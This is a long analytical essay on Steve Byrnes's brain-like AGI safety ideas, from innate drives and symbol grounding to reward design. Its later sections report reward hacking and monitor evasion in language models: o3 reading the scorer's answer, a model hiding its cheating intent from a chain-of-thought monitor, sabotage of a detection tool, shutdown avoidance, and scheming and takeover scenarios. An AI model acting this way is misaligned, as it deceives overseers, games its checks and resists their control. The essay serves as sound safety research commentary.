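Dopamine does not seem to carry a single number from a reward system to a learner, which makes the boundary between them harder to draw. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained mice to respond to one tone for food and another for water. Most of the dopamine neurons they recorded responded to both tones (72% of 84 in hungry mice and 62% of 69 in thirsty mice). But hunger made the response to the food tone larger than the response to the water tone, and thirst did the opposite. Activating the hunger cells in well-fed mice also amplified only the response to the food tone.

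Because the same neurons respond to both tones, making them more excitable would have amplified both responses. Mamaligas and colleagues therefore think that hunger acts on the signals before they reach these neurons, possibly at an early stage of sensory processing. If so, even before any reward signal arrives, the body's needs influence regions that Byrnes counts as learning regions. Earlier work they cite found that food and water in the gut activate largely different dopamine neurons. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the rear part of the striatum responds to threats.

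These findings are a problem for the view that dopamine is the reward in textbook RL. They are less of a problem for Byrnes, who already expects the steering subsystem to send many different training signals.

Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain does textbook RL. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and their colleagues argued in *Science* that dopamine doesn't carry a prediction error. They proposed that when something important happens, an animal looks back to find what usually comes before it. Naoshige Uchida's laboratory has since replied that TD learning can explain similar results if the model represents the time between trials properly. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may learn directly what to do, without computing values.

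If Hayden and Niv are right, the critic in Byrnes's model would need replacing. But an animal that learns what to do still needs some outcomes to count as successes. Jeong's theory also needs some events, such as getting food, to matter to the animal from the start. Neither proposal removes the need for hardwired motivation, though both could change the account of how it trains the rest of the brain.

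### Does the brain have a fear circuit?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett questions whether emotions come from dedicated circuits. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), she argues that the brain constructs each instance of fear or anger from sensations inside the body, the situation and concepts learned from other people. It might interpret a racing heart as fear on a cliff, excitement before a race or anger in an argument. In a 2019 review, she and four colleagues reported that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. This is hard to explain if anger is a fixed program with its own facial expression.

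Barrett's theory conflicts with Byrnes's less than it first appears to. In *Two subsystems*, he says that nobody should expect each innate circuit to match one English word for an emotion. He distinguishes the concept of altruism, which people learn, from the innate circuitry that makes some altruistic acts feel good. Similarly, the mouse doesn't need a concept of fear to run from the dark disc. Barrett accepts that newborns regulate their bodies and feel pleasant or unpleasant.

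Barrett and Byrnes disagree about how much else is built in. If Barrett is right, researchers who look for guilt or pride in the hypothalamus may find only a few general signals that culture has turned into many different feelings. Byrnes would then have to attribute much more of human social life to learning than he does now.

### Testing the claim about location

The evidence that brains have hardwired sources of reward is very strong. The salt experiment is the most convincing part, because it rules out the obvious ways the rats could have learned what they came to want. The evidence that these sources lie only in the hypothalamus and brainstem is much weaker. Those regions clearly contain many of them, but most of the experiments were not designed to rule out sources elsewhere. Wei's results on the amygdala and Zuker's on taste both give reason to suspect that some exist.

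A useful experiment would be to prevent the connections in a mouse's amygdala from changing with experience, starting at birth, and then show the adult mouse a dark disc. If the amygdala has to learn its part in freezing, the mouse should not freeze normally. If it did, the amygdala would contain a useful built-in circuit, contrary to Byrnes's classification. A failure to freeze would be harder to interpret, because the treatment might also stop the amygdala from developing properly.

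Taste offers a cleaner test. Researchers could tube-feed mice from birth with food that tastes neither sweet nor bitter, and then activate the "sweet" cells in the cortex. If the mice learned to seek out places where this happened, even while the researchers silenced the taste cells and reward circuits of the brainstem and hypothalamus, the cortex would have its own source of reward. If the preference disappeared when those circuits were silenced, Byrnes's view would gain support. Researchers could use detailed maps of cell types and wiring to decide where else to look.

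### Why a machine could differ

Neither result would settle how to build an AGI. Evolution had to specify an animal's drives through its genes, before the animal had learned anything. Engineers can wait until a network has learned, examine what its parts represent, and attach a reward to one of those parts or retrain the network. They can also copy a trained network, which no animal can do with its brain. So even if every mammal kept its drives in a separate region, a machine might not need one, and language models already pursue goals without one.

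Engineers could also separate motivation from learning even if brains did not. Shan and colleagues gave their simulated vehicles a separate component for internal needs such as battery level, and this design would work just as well if the hypothalamus did not exist. People can inspect a separate component and change it without retraining everything else.

If a machine's learner starts untrained, and its designers have to write the reward before they know how the learner will represent the world, they will have to make a fixed rule respond to things that only the learner can recognise. The same problem arises in brains, where genes set the fixed rule.

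## How can a simple circuit reward something only the learner understands?

Genes can wire the tongue's sugar receptors to a reward circuit in advance, but no receptor detects popularity. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that seems to imply he is stupid. The remark hurts, but he can understand it only through concepts of Rita, politics and conversation that his cortex learned during his life. Some hardwired circuit has to react to the cortical activity this remark produces, but not to the activity produced by a remark about the weather.

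Byrnes calls this the symbol-grounding problem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he describes a person's whole understanding of the world as a large, unlabeled data structure. One entry might be "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823", and neither genes nor a programmer could specify in advance which patterns will stand for an insult.

Perception and planning are easier to specify than reward because the same methods work whatever concepts the learner forms. A model that predicts what the eyes will see next gets the correct answer from the eyes a moment later. A planner can search through plans about debt the same way it searches through plans about nuts. But somebody has to specify which outcomes are good, and no sense organ detects whether an action was honest. Learning to connect insults with hurt doesn't solve the problem, because it would require a teaching signal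 from something that already responded to insults.

A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory, guessed that the brain's hardwired reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code to describe, while everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. If that is roughly right, the circuitry can't list everything people will want, so it has to start their learning off in the right direction.

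### Chicks that will approach a cat

In filial imprinting, a young bird becomes attached to something it sees soon after hatching. This is a clear example of a crude detector triggering learning. Genes can't contain a picture of one particular mother, so a gosling has to learn what she looks like. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) mentions that the zoologist Konrad Lorenz had goslings that imprinted on his boots.

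Byrnes suggests how this could work. For a few hours after hatching, a simple innate detector in a gosling's midbrain responds to anything roughly like a mother. Its signal trains a predictor, which learns the appearance of whatever the gosling is looking at. Because the genes fix where the predictor's output goes, a hardwired circuit can use it to reward the gosling for staying close to that object.

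Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, tested what the detector responds to. They hatched 765 chicks in total darkness, gave each one half an hour on a treadmill in the dark, then put it in a runway with a screen at each end. Each screen showed 13 moving points of light. In one film, the points followed the joints of a walking hen. In the "scrambled" version, each point moved as before but from a different starting position, so human viewers no longer saw a hen. They measured where each chick spent its time over six minutes.

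| Films on the two screens | Chicks' preference |
|---|---|
| Walking hen and a rigid, rotating hen shape | Walking hen |
| Walking hen and random motion | Walking hen |
| Scrambled hen and either rigid or random motion | Scrambled hen |
| Walking cat and either rigid or random motion | Walking cat |
| Walking hen and scrambled hen | None |
| Walking hen and walking cat | None |

The chicks evidently had a built-in preference for the way vertebrates move, with some points keeping a fixed distance from each other while others shift. A cat also moves this way and might eat them, but a chick that hatches under a hen will almost certainly see the hen first, so the detector doesn't need to be more precise.

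The experiment measured what chicks approached, and a lasting attachment might need more. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) gives better evidence that the detector and the learner are separate. When researchers destroyed a region of the forebrain that chicks need for imprinting, the chicks lost their learned preference for an artificial object such as a coloured box. But chicks that had been with a stuffed jungle fowl kept some of their preference for it. Even chicks with no visual experience will approach a stuffed fowl, duck or polecat.

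In Byrnes's sketch, the predictor stops learning for good after the first hours, which does not fit McCabe's review. Chicks that have imprinted on one ball can come to prefer another after long exposure to it, and the first preference can return after a few days alone. Byrnes says he hasn't read deeply about imprinting, and his general idea doesn't depend on the predictor permanently ceasing to learn.

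The idea is harder to extend to concepts such as honesty. A chick can learn a lot about its mother by looking at her. Honesty has no characteristic shape or movement, so a detector could respond only to something that often accompanies it, and the learner might come to value that instead.

### A spider under the sofa

A woman sees a spider run across the floor and disappear under her sofa. While it was visible, a detector in her brainstem could respond to its shape and movement, and the reward function could impose a penalty. Once the spider is hidden, the detector has nothing to respond to, although she is hardly any safer. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that genes can't build a direct detector for a spider that is nearby but out of sight. The only clue is that thinking of the hidden spider involves many of the same concepts as seeing one.

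This overlap would make her value function carry over some of the fear at first. Suppose a visible spider brings a reward of −10 and her estimate for a hidden one starts at −8. The table applies the TD rule, with a learning rate of 0.5, to a series of spiders that hide and never come back.

| Hidden spiders so far | Reward from the detector alone | Value afterwards | Reward with a learned predictor | Value afterwards |
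|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −8 | – | −8 |
| 1 | 0 | −4 | −8 | −8 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −8 | −8 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −8 | −8 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −8 | −8 |

With the detector alone, she soon learns that hidden spiders bring no penalty. She could then deal with a visible spider by shutting her eyes. The resemblance between seen and unseen spiders delays this but can't prevent it, because every hidden spider gives her more evidence that the two situations bring different rewards.

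Byrnes concludes that the generalisation has to happen before the reward, so that it can affect the reward. One of his thought assessors learns to predict the brainstem's alarm reaction. After a few encounters with spiders, it responds to the word "spider", to a web, or to the thought of something under the sofa. Its output can then trigger the alarm and the penalty even when the detector does not fire. The last two columns of the table show that the penalty continues, so the value function has nothing to unlearn. In the same way, somebody who realises that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment can get a reward just by thinking.

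This only works if the predictor doesn't unlearn its response too. If the detector doesn't fire, the predictor's output would seem to be wrong, and if the predictor learned from that error, its output would fade just as the value did. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives two reasons why it might not. The brainstem can accept the predictor's output when it has no better information, which leaves no error to learn from. Byrnes also suggests that this kind of predictor learns only while the person is paying attention to what is in front of her.

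But a mistaken fear could then keep itself going forever, so the brain also needs a way to end false alarms. In Byrnes's account of young children's fear of strangers, the brainstem gradually relaxes if a stranger has been there for a while and nothing bad has happened. The timing is a difficult compromise, because the learner stops fearing the spider under the sofa if the brainstem relaxes too soon, but harmless things stay frightening for years if it relaxes too late.

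The predictor also has to attach the alarm to the right concept. If the woman was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared, she might learn to be alarmed by Taylor Swift. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing her attention onto the spider before the predictor learns. He calls the detectors and predictors "rock-solid" parts of his account and is less certain about the role of attention.

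His claim that an ordinary learner would come to regard a hidden spider as fine is slightly too strong. If one hidden spider in four came back into view at the next step, TD learning with a discount factor of 0.9 would give hidden spiders a value of −2.25, so the learner would still fear them because they might reappear. The predictor matters more when the thing never comes into view, as with a friend who is ill in another country.

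### Honesty for an engineer

Engineers could copy this arrangement or use methods that evolution didn't have. Suppose they want an AGI to value honesty. After a year of work, the AGI discovers that it can give people a false belief by telling them only true things in a carefully chosen order. It forms a concept of this trick, which no human language has a word for. A good reward function should count the trick as dishonest.

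The engineers might begin with labelled examples. Byrnes has suggested this approach for human flourishing, though he calls it lousy and thinks it has only some chance of working. The AGI watches many videos while people mark the moments that show human flourishing or in which somebody says those words. These labels train a predictor, and the AGI then gets more reward for thoughts that activate the predictor more strongly. This resembles imprinting, with human labellers in place of the midbrain detector.

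To train the predictor to recognise honesty, labellers would mark lies and frank admissions in videos. If every lie in the videos contains a false statement, the predictor may learn to respond to false statements, and it would then miss a new trick that deceives without one. Adding labelled examples of the trick would help, but somebody would have to discover it first.

A language model could replace many of the labels. The engineers could give it a record of what the AGI did and ask whether the AGI was honest. Genes never had access to a system that already had the concept and that people could direct to it with a word. For concepts that people often write about, this solves a large part of the problem.

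But the language model would be applying its own concept to the record, and the AGI's concept would stay hidden. In this case, the record would show a series of true sentences. If the AGI's important thoughts were not in words, somebody would have to translate them, which would raise the original problem again. A language model that stopped learning would also fall further behind as the AGI invented concepts, and the AGI might even learn to cheat it.

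People could try to grade the AGI's thoughts. Byrnes guesses that an AGI running at human speed might have ten thoughts a second. If a person took five seconds to judge each one, keeping up would take 50 people working at all times, or 500 for an AGI that ran ten times faster. The graders would also be looking at unlabelled patterns, which Byrnes compares to judging how well Magnus Carlsen is playing chess from a list of the connections in his brain.

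A reader objected that the graders could look at learned predictions in familiar terms, such as honesty, instead of the raw patterns. Byrnes accepted this but pointed out that people already know they want honesty, so a program might as well do the grading. The method would still depend on the honesty predictor being right about the new trick.

The engineers could also make the reward depend on the AGI's internal state. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what is visible from outside, and notes that nearly all published reward functions are of this kind. Curiosity is an exception because it depends on what the agent has yet to learn. He thinks human social drives also depend on a rudimentary reading of the learner's state.

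To do this for honesty, engineers could record the AGI's internal activity in honest and dishonest situations, find a direction in that activity that separates the two, and build a probe that measures it. The probe has an advantage over a language model that reads the record, because it might respond to the trick even though every sentence was true, if the AGI represents the trick as a form of deception.

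A commenter on *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* pointed out that a learner's representations keep changing, so a predictor that doesn't adapt will slowly lose accuracy. Suppose the honesty signal keeps its strength but its direction turns by 60 degrees. The probe's reading would fall by half, although the AGI was as honest as before. At 90 degrees, the reading would be zero. Engineers could retrain the probe, but they would need new labelled examples, and they might have none for the trick.

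### Are learned concepts out of reach?

Turner thinks genes are in much the same position as these engineers. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, he argues that genes can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, and only then, because the concept of death doesn't form in a predictable place in the brain. He says the same of thoughts about family, cheating on a partner or another person's status. He accepts that genes could build a detector for cute faces. He infers that human values come from fairly simple hardwired machinery plus learning. This inference became the starting point of shard theory.

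One reply is that the concept of a person might reliably form in the same position relative to simpler concepts, such as edges and shapes. Turner objects that people who are blind from birth develop a very different layout of concepts. A circuit that checked the usual position would miss their concept of a person, yet they still care about others.

This is a good argument against a circuit that reads from a fixed place, but not against Byrnes's predictors. Genes would fix only where a predictor sends its output and which signal trains it, and learning would determine which concepts activate it. In a blind baby, the same predictor could learn from voices and touch.

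Turner at first put the chance that genes have evolved access to such thoughts below 4%. He raised it to 8% after talking to Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of research that traced chicks' pecking to movements they made in the egg. The imprinting research gives some support to his caution about the word "innate". Vallortigara and colleagues used the treadmill because earlier work had shown that chicks need such activity to develop their built-in preferences, but their chicks had never seen anything move before the test.

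People are also very consistent in what they come to care about. Nearly everywhere, they care about their children, their friends and what others think of them, and hardly anybody cares how many leaves are on a tree. Shared experience explains part of this, since somebody has fed every child who survives. But children also see plenty of leaves, so something must make them care about some concepts more than others. Turner himself asks why people almost always care about each other if genes can't reward thoughts about people. The consistency suggests that genes have a strong indirect influence, which is compatible with his argument because he rules out only direct access to such thoughts.

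A critic of Turner's essay suggested how that influence might work. Animals had circuits for controlling hunger and responding to danger long before they had a cortex. As the cortex learns to predict the body's signals, its concepts become connected to those older circuits. For example, the thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates the old fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that this mechanism gives genes access to abstract concepts.

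Imprinting shows that a crude detector can lead an animal to value one particular object, and fear of a hidden spider shows that a thought can come to trigger a hardwired reaction. Neither shows how a person comes to value fairness. Byrnes accepts that the problem may have no solution, and he would then have to give up the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. In Foresight Institute's *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, he says he has no good answer to which reward function would produce a desire for revenge, a sense of fairness or "wanting to hang out with the cool kids".

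### A test with broken promises

A convincing solution would work for a concept that no sense organ could detect, with a reward written before the learner had formed that concept. Researchers could test a solution in a simulated world where agents trade goods now for a promise of goods later. The fixed part of each agent would receive only simple inputs, such as a partner's angry cry, and the outputs of learned predictors. The researchers would know which promises had been broken because they ran the simulation.

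Designers could train 20 agents with the same reward function but different random starting points, and make some of them blind. Each agent should get a penalty just for planning to break a promise, even if the partner would never find out, but not when a partner is angry about something else. An agent that had only learned to avoid angry partners would fail both tests. If all 20 passed, that would show that the designers hadn't needed to know where the concept of breaking a promise would form.

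The researchers would then introduce new kinds of promise, such as insurance or a debt that one agent sells to another, while the agents kept learning. If breaking a promise still triggered the penalty, without new labels or changes to the reward function, the problem would be solved for that concept in that world.

Tests in animals could begin with a simpler case, the thought of another member of the species. To find hypothalamic or brainstem cells that signal this thought, Byrnes suggests starting from a known detector, such as one for faces, and tracing its connections. In mice, such cells should respond to another mouse at the first meeting and, after training, to a tone that means a mouse is behind a door. If silencing the learned predictors removed only the response to the tone, that would be good evidence that brains use the mechanism Byrnes proposes for the hidden spider.

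## Does a learner come to want what its reward was meant to encourage?

Even if designers find a way to reward honesty, or anything else they care about, they can't be sure that training will produce an agent that wants it. In specification gaming, the reward function gives a high score to behaviour the designers did not want, or a low score to behaviour they did. In goal misgeneralization, the agent's learned values depart from the reward function in new situations.

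In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. Players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, ramming other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), Byrnes retells the story of a program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. It chose squares so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default.

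The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from a 2022 paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still ran to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before, and often went straight past the coin. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour one goal over the other. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

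A designer can tell the two failures apart by checking how the reward function scores the bad behaviour. If the score is high, as it is for circling in the lagoon, the fault is in the reward. The fault is in what the agent learned if the behaviour gets no reward, as with running past the coin.

Many researchers use "reward hacking" to mean specification gaming, but some use it only for gaming that happens during training. A commenter on *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* makes this distinction and points out that Palisade Research, in its 2025 paper on reasoning models, claimed only to have shown specification gaming. The models cheated at chess after the researchers told them to win, but they weren't being trained at the time.

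### Why people refuse a rewarding drug

A woman who has never tried heroin can be determined not to, even though her reward function would score the first dose very highly. She has never had that reward, so it can't affect her plans. When she imagines taking the drug, her brain rates the idea using its learned value function, and she has heard enough about heroin to find the idea horrible. Any agent that plans has to work like this, because a reward function scores what is happening now, not what the agent is planning.

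Suppose a woman who has never taken heroin gives taking it a value of −20, and a dose would bring a reward of 100. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no later rewards, one dose would raise the value to 40, and she would want more. She can foresee this, which is a good reason to avoid the first dose. Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design* that some people change their own reward to fit their values. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects.

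Most people would side with the woman, but Byrnes asks them to imagine that they had written her reward function. They could no longer predict what she would do by reading it. Usually the reward corrects an agent's values after it acts, but some actions make correction impossible. An agent might copy itself to a computer outside the laboratory, or rewrite its reward function. In most designs for agents that plan, a term of the reward function that has never been triggered has no influence on what the agent wants. So a robot that had never injured anyone might delete the penalty for injuring people to keep its desires from changing.

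The heroin example shows that a planner consults its values first, but it is less clear that the woman's values depart from her reward. Addiction can bring years of illness, debt and lost friends, all of which would produce negative reward through her innate drives, so −20 may be a fair estimate of the total. A better test would be a drug that gave lifelong pleasure and did no harm. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine of roughly this kind, and in surveys most people say they would refuse to use it. This suggests that human values can depart from reward, although people might choose differently if the offer were real.

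### Lying and getting caught

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because it can only arrive when something detects the lie. Such a penalty could train a learner to lie without getting caught. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that any reward based only on visible behaviour will eventually produce an AGI that pretends to cooperate while it looks for a chance to escape control.

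He reasons that no check is perfect, so the agent will sometimes break a rule and benefit. Over time it will learn to follow rules except when it can get away with breaking them. Small deceptions will then lead to larger ones. He expects the agent to want most of all to get a copy of itself onto the internet, because a powerful ally outside the laboratory would help with almost any goal. The copy could buy computing time for an agent that wanted to win games, or blackmail the staff for one that wanted a high reward.

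The two penalties are the same for rewards of this kind, but whether the agent learns to lie depends on whether it can predict when somebody will catch it. Suppose its reward is 2 for an undetected lie, −10 for a detected lie, and 0 for an honest answer, and that people check half of its answers carefully and the rest hardly at all.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Average reward for lying |
|---|---|---|
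| Carefully checked answers | 50% | −4 |
| Barely checked answers | 2% | 1.76 |
| Agent can't tell which is which | 26% | −1.12 |

An agent should always be honest if it can't tell the situations apart, but if it can, it should lie whenever people are barely checking. Raising the penalty above 98 would make honesty the better choice even then, though no penalty could deter a lie that was certain to escape detection.

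Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn when its supervisors can check its honesty and when they can't. A value function can already learn that Pac-Man should avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue, and "be honest except when nobody can check" is the same sort of rule. He seems right, since an agent that couldn't work out what its supervisors knew would hardly count as AGI.

Designers could set honeypots, which are traps that look like safe opportunities to misbehave but are closely watched. Byrnes doubts that punishing an agent for falling into them would change what it wants. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and suffered for it each time. If a riot left the guards dead and the gate open, the prisoner would still leave, because he had learned only that attempts like his earlier ones fail. The comparison works for an agent that already wants to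 escape, but it is less convincing while training is still forming the agent's desires, because the prisoner wanted freedom before he was imprisoned.

Other AIs could also help with the checking. Byrnes first replied that they would be imperfect too, and a commenter accused him of treating the misbehaving AI as flawless and its monitors as deeply flawed. The monitors need only be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes conceded that they might stop an agent from going very far wrong, but he still thinks it would want to break the rules. He says his argument is about what the agent wants, not whether it would get the chance to act on it.

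The step from small deceptions to large ones has the least support. Byrnes compares the agent to a child who enjoys climbing trees and sincerely says he would like to go to outer space. The same commenter objected that training rewards only actions in a limited period, so an agent should learn to seek power only if power brings reward within that period. Byrnes answered that planners aren't limited in this way, citing his ten-year-old son's thirty-year career plan. The example shows that a planner can have goals far beyond its experience, but not that rewards for small lies will give it the goal of escaping. The argument supports the commenter's suggested conclusion, that this might happen, better than it supports Byrnes's claim that such rewards are "doomed".

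One possible remedy is to reward or punish the agent's thoughts as well. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried something close to this with a language model that wrote out its reasoning while learning to program. It had learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests ran. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60%. The researchers then penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. A little of this training helped, but with more of it the model kept cheating and stopped writing down its intention to do so.

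Written reasoning is a kind of output, so this doesn't test a reward based directly on an agent's internal activity. But another commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that an agent could learn to fake internal signs of sincerity too. Byrnes partly agreed, since he thinks rewards that depend on thoughts are necessary for safety but not sufficient. He gives curiosity as an example of an insufficient one.

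### Fitting desires too closely or too loosely

If training teaches an agent to exploit its reward, designers might consider stopping the training. A brain-like AGI would learn facts, and it would also learn from its reward what to want. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes considers freezing the AGI's desires while it keeps learning facts.

The longer an agent's desires keep adjusting, the better they fit the reward function, including its mistakes. If the reward includes people's feedback, an agent whose desires fit the reward function very closely might force people to give it good ratings by kidnapping their families. It might also seize control of the machinery that delivers the reward, which researchers call wireheading.

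Freezing an agent's desires causes different problems. Its desires may then depend on accidents of training, such as which experiences came first, so nobody could predict them from the reward function. Byrnes is more worried about how the agent will apply its desires to new cases. Suppose it strongly and permanently wants to be helpful. Its concept of helpfulness is a loose bundle of associations, and these conflict when it considers whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of her faith. A person would think about the possibilities and notice how each one felt, drawing on innate social drives. Byrnes thinks an agent without such drives might form a preference almost at random.

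A commenter replied that language models such as Claude Opus already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions acquired in training. He added that for most of history hardly anybody objected to slavery, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. His second point shows that people with a full set of social drives can also apply their values badly.

Designers could try to stop training when the agent has learned what they meant but not yet how to exploit the reward. Statisticians similarly stop training a model early, before it starts to fit the noise in the data. This works when the true pattern is simpler than the noise, so the model learns it first. Byrnes doubts that the intended desire is simpler, because an agent has to keep track of what people believe whether it wants to avoid misleading them or only to avoid getting caught.

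He thinks an agent would probably first learn to avoid getting caught. Suppose it misleads people 20 times and they punish it the 14 times they notice. A penalty followed all 14 detected deceptions but only 14 of the 20 overall. Getting caught is therefore the better predictor of a penalty from the start, so stopping the learning early would preserve the wrong desire.

Byrnes sees more hope in blocking some changes and allowing others. The brain may already do this, if the predictor that makes people fear a hidden spider learns only while they are looking at one. In 2023, Byrnes also proposed finding a concept such as human flourishing inside the agent, making it a very strong desire, and preventing any other desire from becoming as strong. Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about this proposal because the concept would still shift as the agent learned more.

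The agent might protect its desires itself, as Byrnes does when he avoids cigarettes so that he won't come to want them. Someone leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. This is good if the agent already has the right desires and bad if it doesn't. Byrnes calls such self-protection a strong default, not a certainty, since people often welcome the way their desires change with age. He offers no solution to the dilemma.

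### Reward hacking in language models

Most of the recent experiments on these failures use language models. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one attempt, o3 was supposed to make a program faster, but it searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring software had already calculated and returned that. On a wider set of tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought o3 cheated more often on the research tasks partly because it could see their scoring code.

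METR also asked o3 whether cheating of this kind was what the user wanted, and it said no all ten times. These answers suggest that specification gaming will not disappear just because an AI is clever enough to understand what its programmers meant, though people sometimes hope it will.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to cheat will misbehave in other ways. They trained models on about a thousand examples of cheating in harmless tasks, such as writing a poem full of the words a grader was looking for. One of them, GPT-4.1, went on to choose ignorant graders over well-informed ones when it could. It also sometimes misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading, such as fantasizing about becoming a dictator and trying to avoid being shut down.

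Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more realistic experiment in November 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by RL on real programming tasks that were open to such cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to programming rewards. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning was deceptive in about half of its answers. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks that it carried out itself.

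The researchers then repeated the training with a short instruction telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The reward function was the same in both cases, so the reward alone didn't determine what the model learned. Whether the model classed its behaviour as wrong also mattered.

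Byrnes's *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026) links the kind of misbehaviour to the kind of training signal.

| Training signal | Misbehaviour that Byrnes expects | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Any human vice, such as jealousy or spite | The 2023 Bing chatbot |
| Approval from people | Flattery | GPT-4o |
| Automatic checks, such as software tests | Ruthless pursuit of whatever passes the check | The Hugging Face break-in |
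| Approval from another language model | Lies and tricks, especially on hard tasks | Ryan Greenblatt's 2026 report on current models |

Byrnes describes the break-in involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face as aggressive and illegal cheating, and mentions similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute.

Companies now combine automatic checks with approval from other models, so Byrnes expects a model to guess which kind of grader it faces and adjust its behaviour to suit. Some users' reports fit this prediction. The classification is a useful hypothesis, but Byrnes says he does not use language models heavily and relies on what others have written. Nobody has tested the hypothesis by changing one signal at a time in otherwise identical models.

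Specification gaming is the result most likely to carry over to a brain-like AGI. It appeared in game-playing agents long before language models, and it requires only a mistake in the reward and a learner good enough to find it.

Cheating may not lead to sabotage in a brain-like AGI as it did in a language model. Language models are trained on many stories in which people who cheat also lie and betray their friends, so training one to cheat may make it act like such people in other ways too. This would explain why telling the model that cheating was acceptable had such a large effect. A brain-like AGI that learned from its own experience might learn to cheat on a test without learning to misbehave in other ways. That would be little reassurance, though, because it would also lack the decent behaviour that language models pick up from human text.

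The good behaviour of many language models is weak evidence about how a brain-like AGI would behave. Developers who train a language model on human approval limit how far that training can change it. Byrnes argues that similar limits would stop a brain-like AGI from learning anything impressive, because it would get most of its abilities by learning from reward.

### An agent that doesn't seek reward

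Some researchers don't expect a trained agent to care about reward at all. Turner, for example, thinks reward merely strengthens whatever the agent was doing when the reward arrived. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists this view as one of three rival predictions. The other two are that powerful AIs will seek reward for its own sake, and that they will have long-term goals that could be almost anything. All three kinds of agent would do well in training, so designers can't tell from training scores which kind they have. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motives resembling reward-seeking.

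Byrnes replies in his FAQ that an agent may want something other than reward and still be dangerous, because the danger comes from its not caring whether people live or die. An agent that wanted a mixture of office supplies, he argues, would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips. He also doesn't expect chance acts of kindness to grow into real kindness if the agent is rewarded for, say, a supervisor's smile, because the smile is an easier concept to learn than kindness and comes immediately before the reward.

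His reply refutes the idea that an agent is safe just because it doesn't seek reward. Turner's argument still matters to a designer because it means that an imperfect reward might produce good motives, although CoinRun shows that such a reward could also easily produce bad ones.

Even an agent with a ruthless goal might have other desires that hold it back. A consequentialist desire is about how the world will be after a plan is complete, such as having a lot of money next year, but desires can also be about what happens along the way. Byrnes borrows the example of a diner who keeps paying a cent to swap his pizza, from onion to pineapple, then to mushroom, then back to pineapple, and so on. He is wasting his money if he cares which pizza he eats, but he is getting what he wants if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth.

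Byrnes sketches a paperclip maker that rates each plan on whether there will eventually be many paperclips and whether people will remain in control. The word "remain" matters because an agent that only wanted people to end up in control could seize power now and hand it back a century later.

Suppose the agent averages two ratings, one for paperclips and one for human control. Asking permission to build a second factory gets 6 and 9, an average of 7.5. Taking over every factory gets 10 and 1, an average of 5.5, so the agent asks permission. If it later invents a way to make far more paperclips after a takeover, and the paperclip rating for that plan rises to 30, the average becomes 15.5 and the agent takes over. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes raises a similar worry, that consequentialist desires will override the others in the long run. He thinks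 an AGI would need both kinds of desire, since nobody completes a difficult project without caring how it turns out.

A designer could make the agent reject any plan that scores below 5 for control. No number of paperclips could then make up for a lower score, but how well this rule worked would depend on how accurately the agent judged control.

### Motives that are good enough

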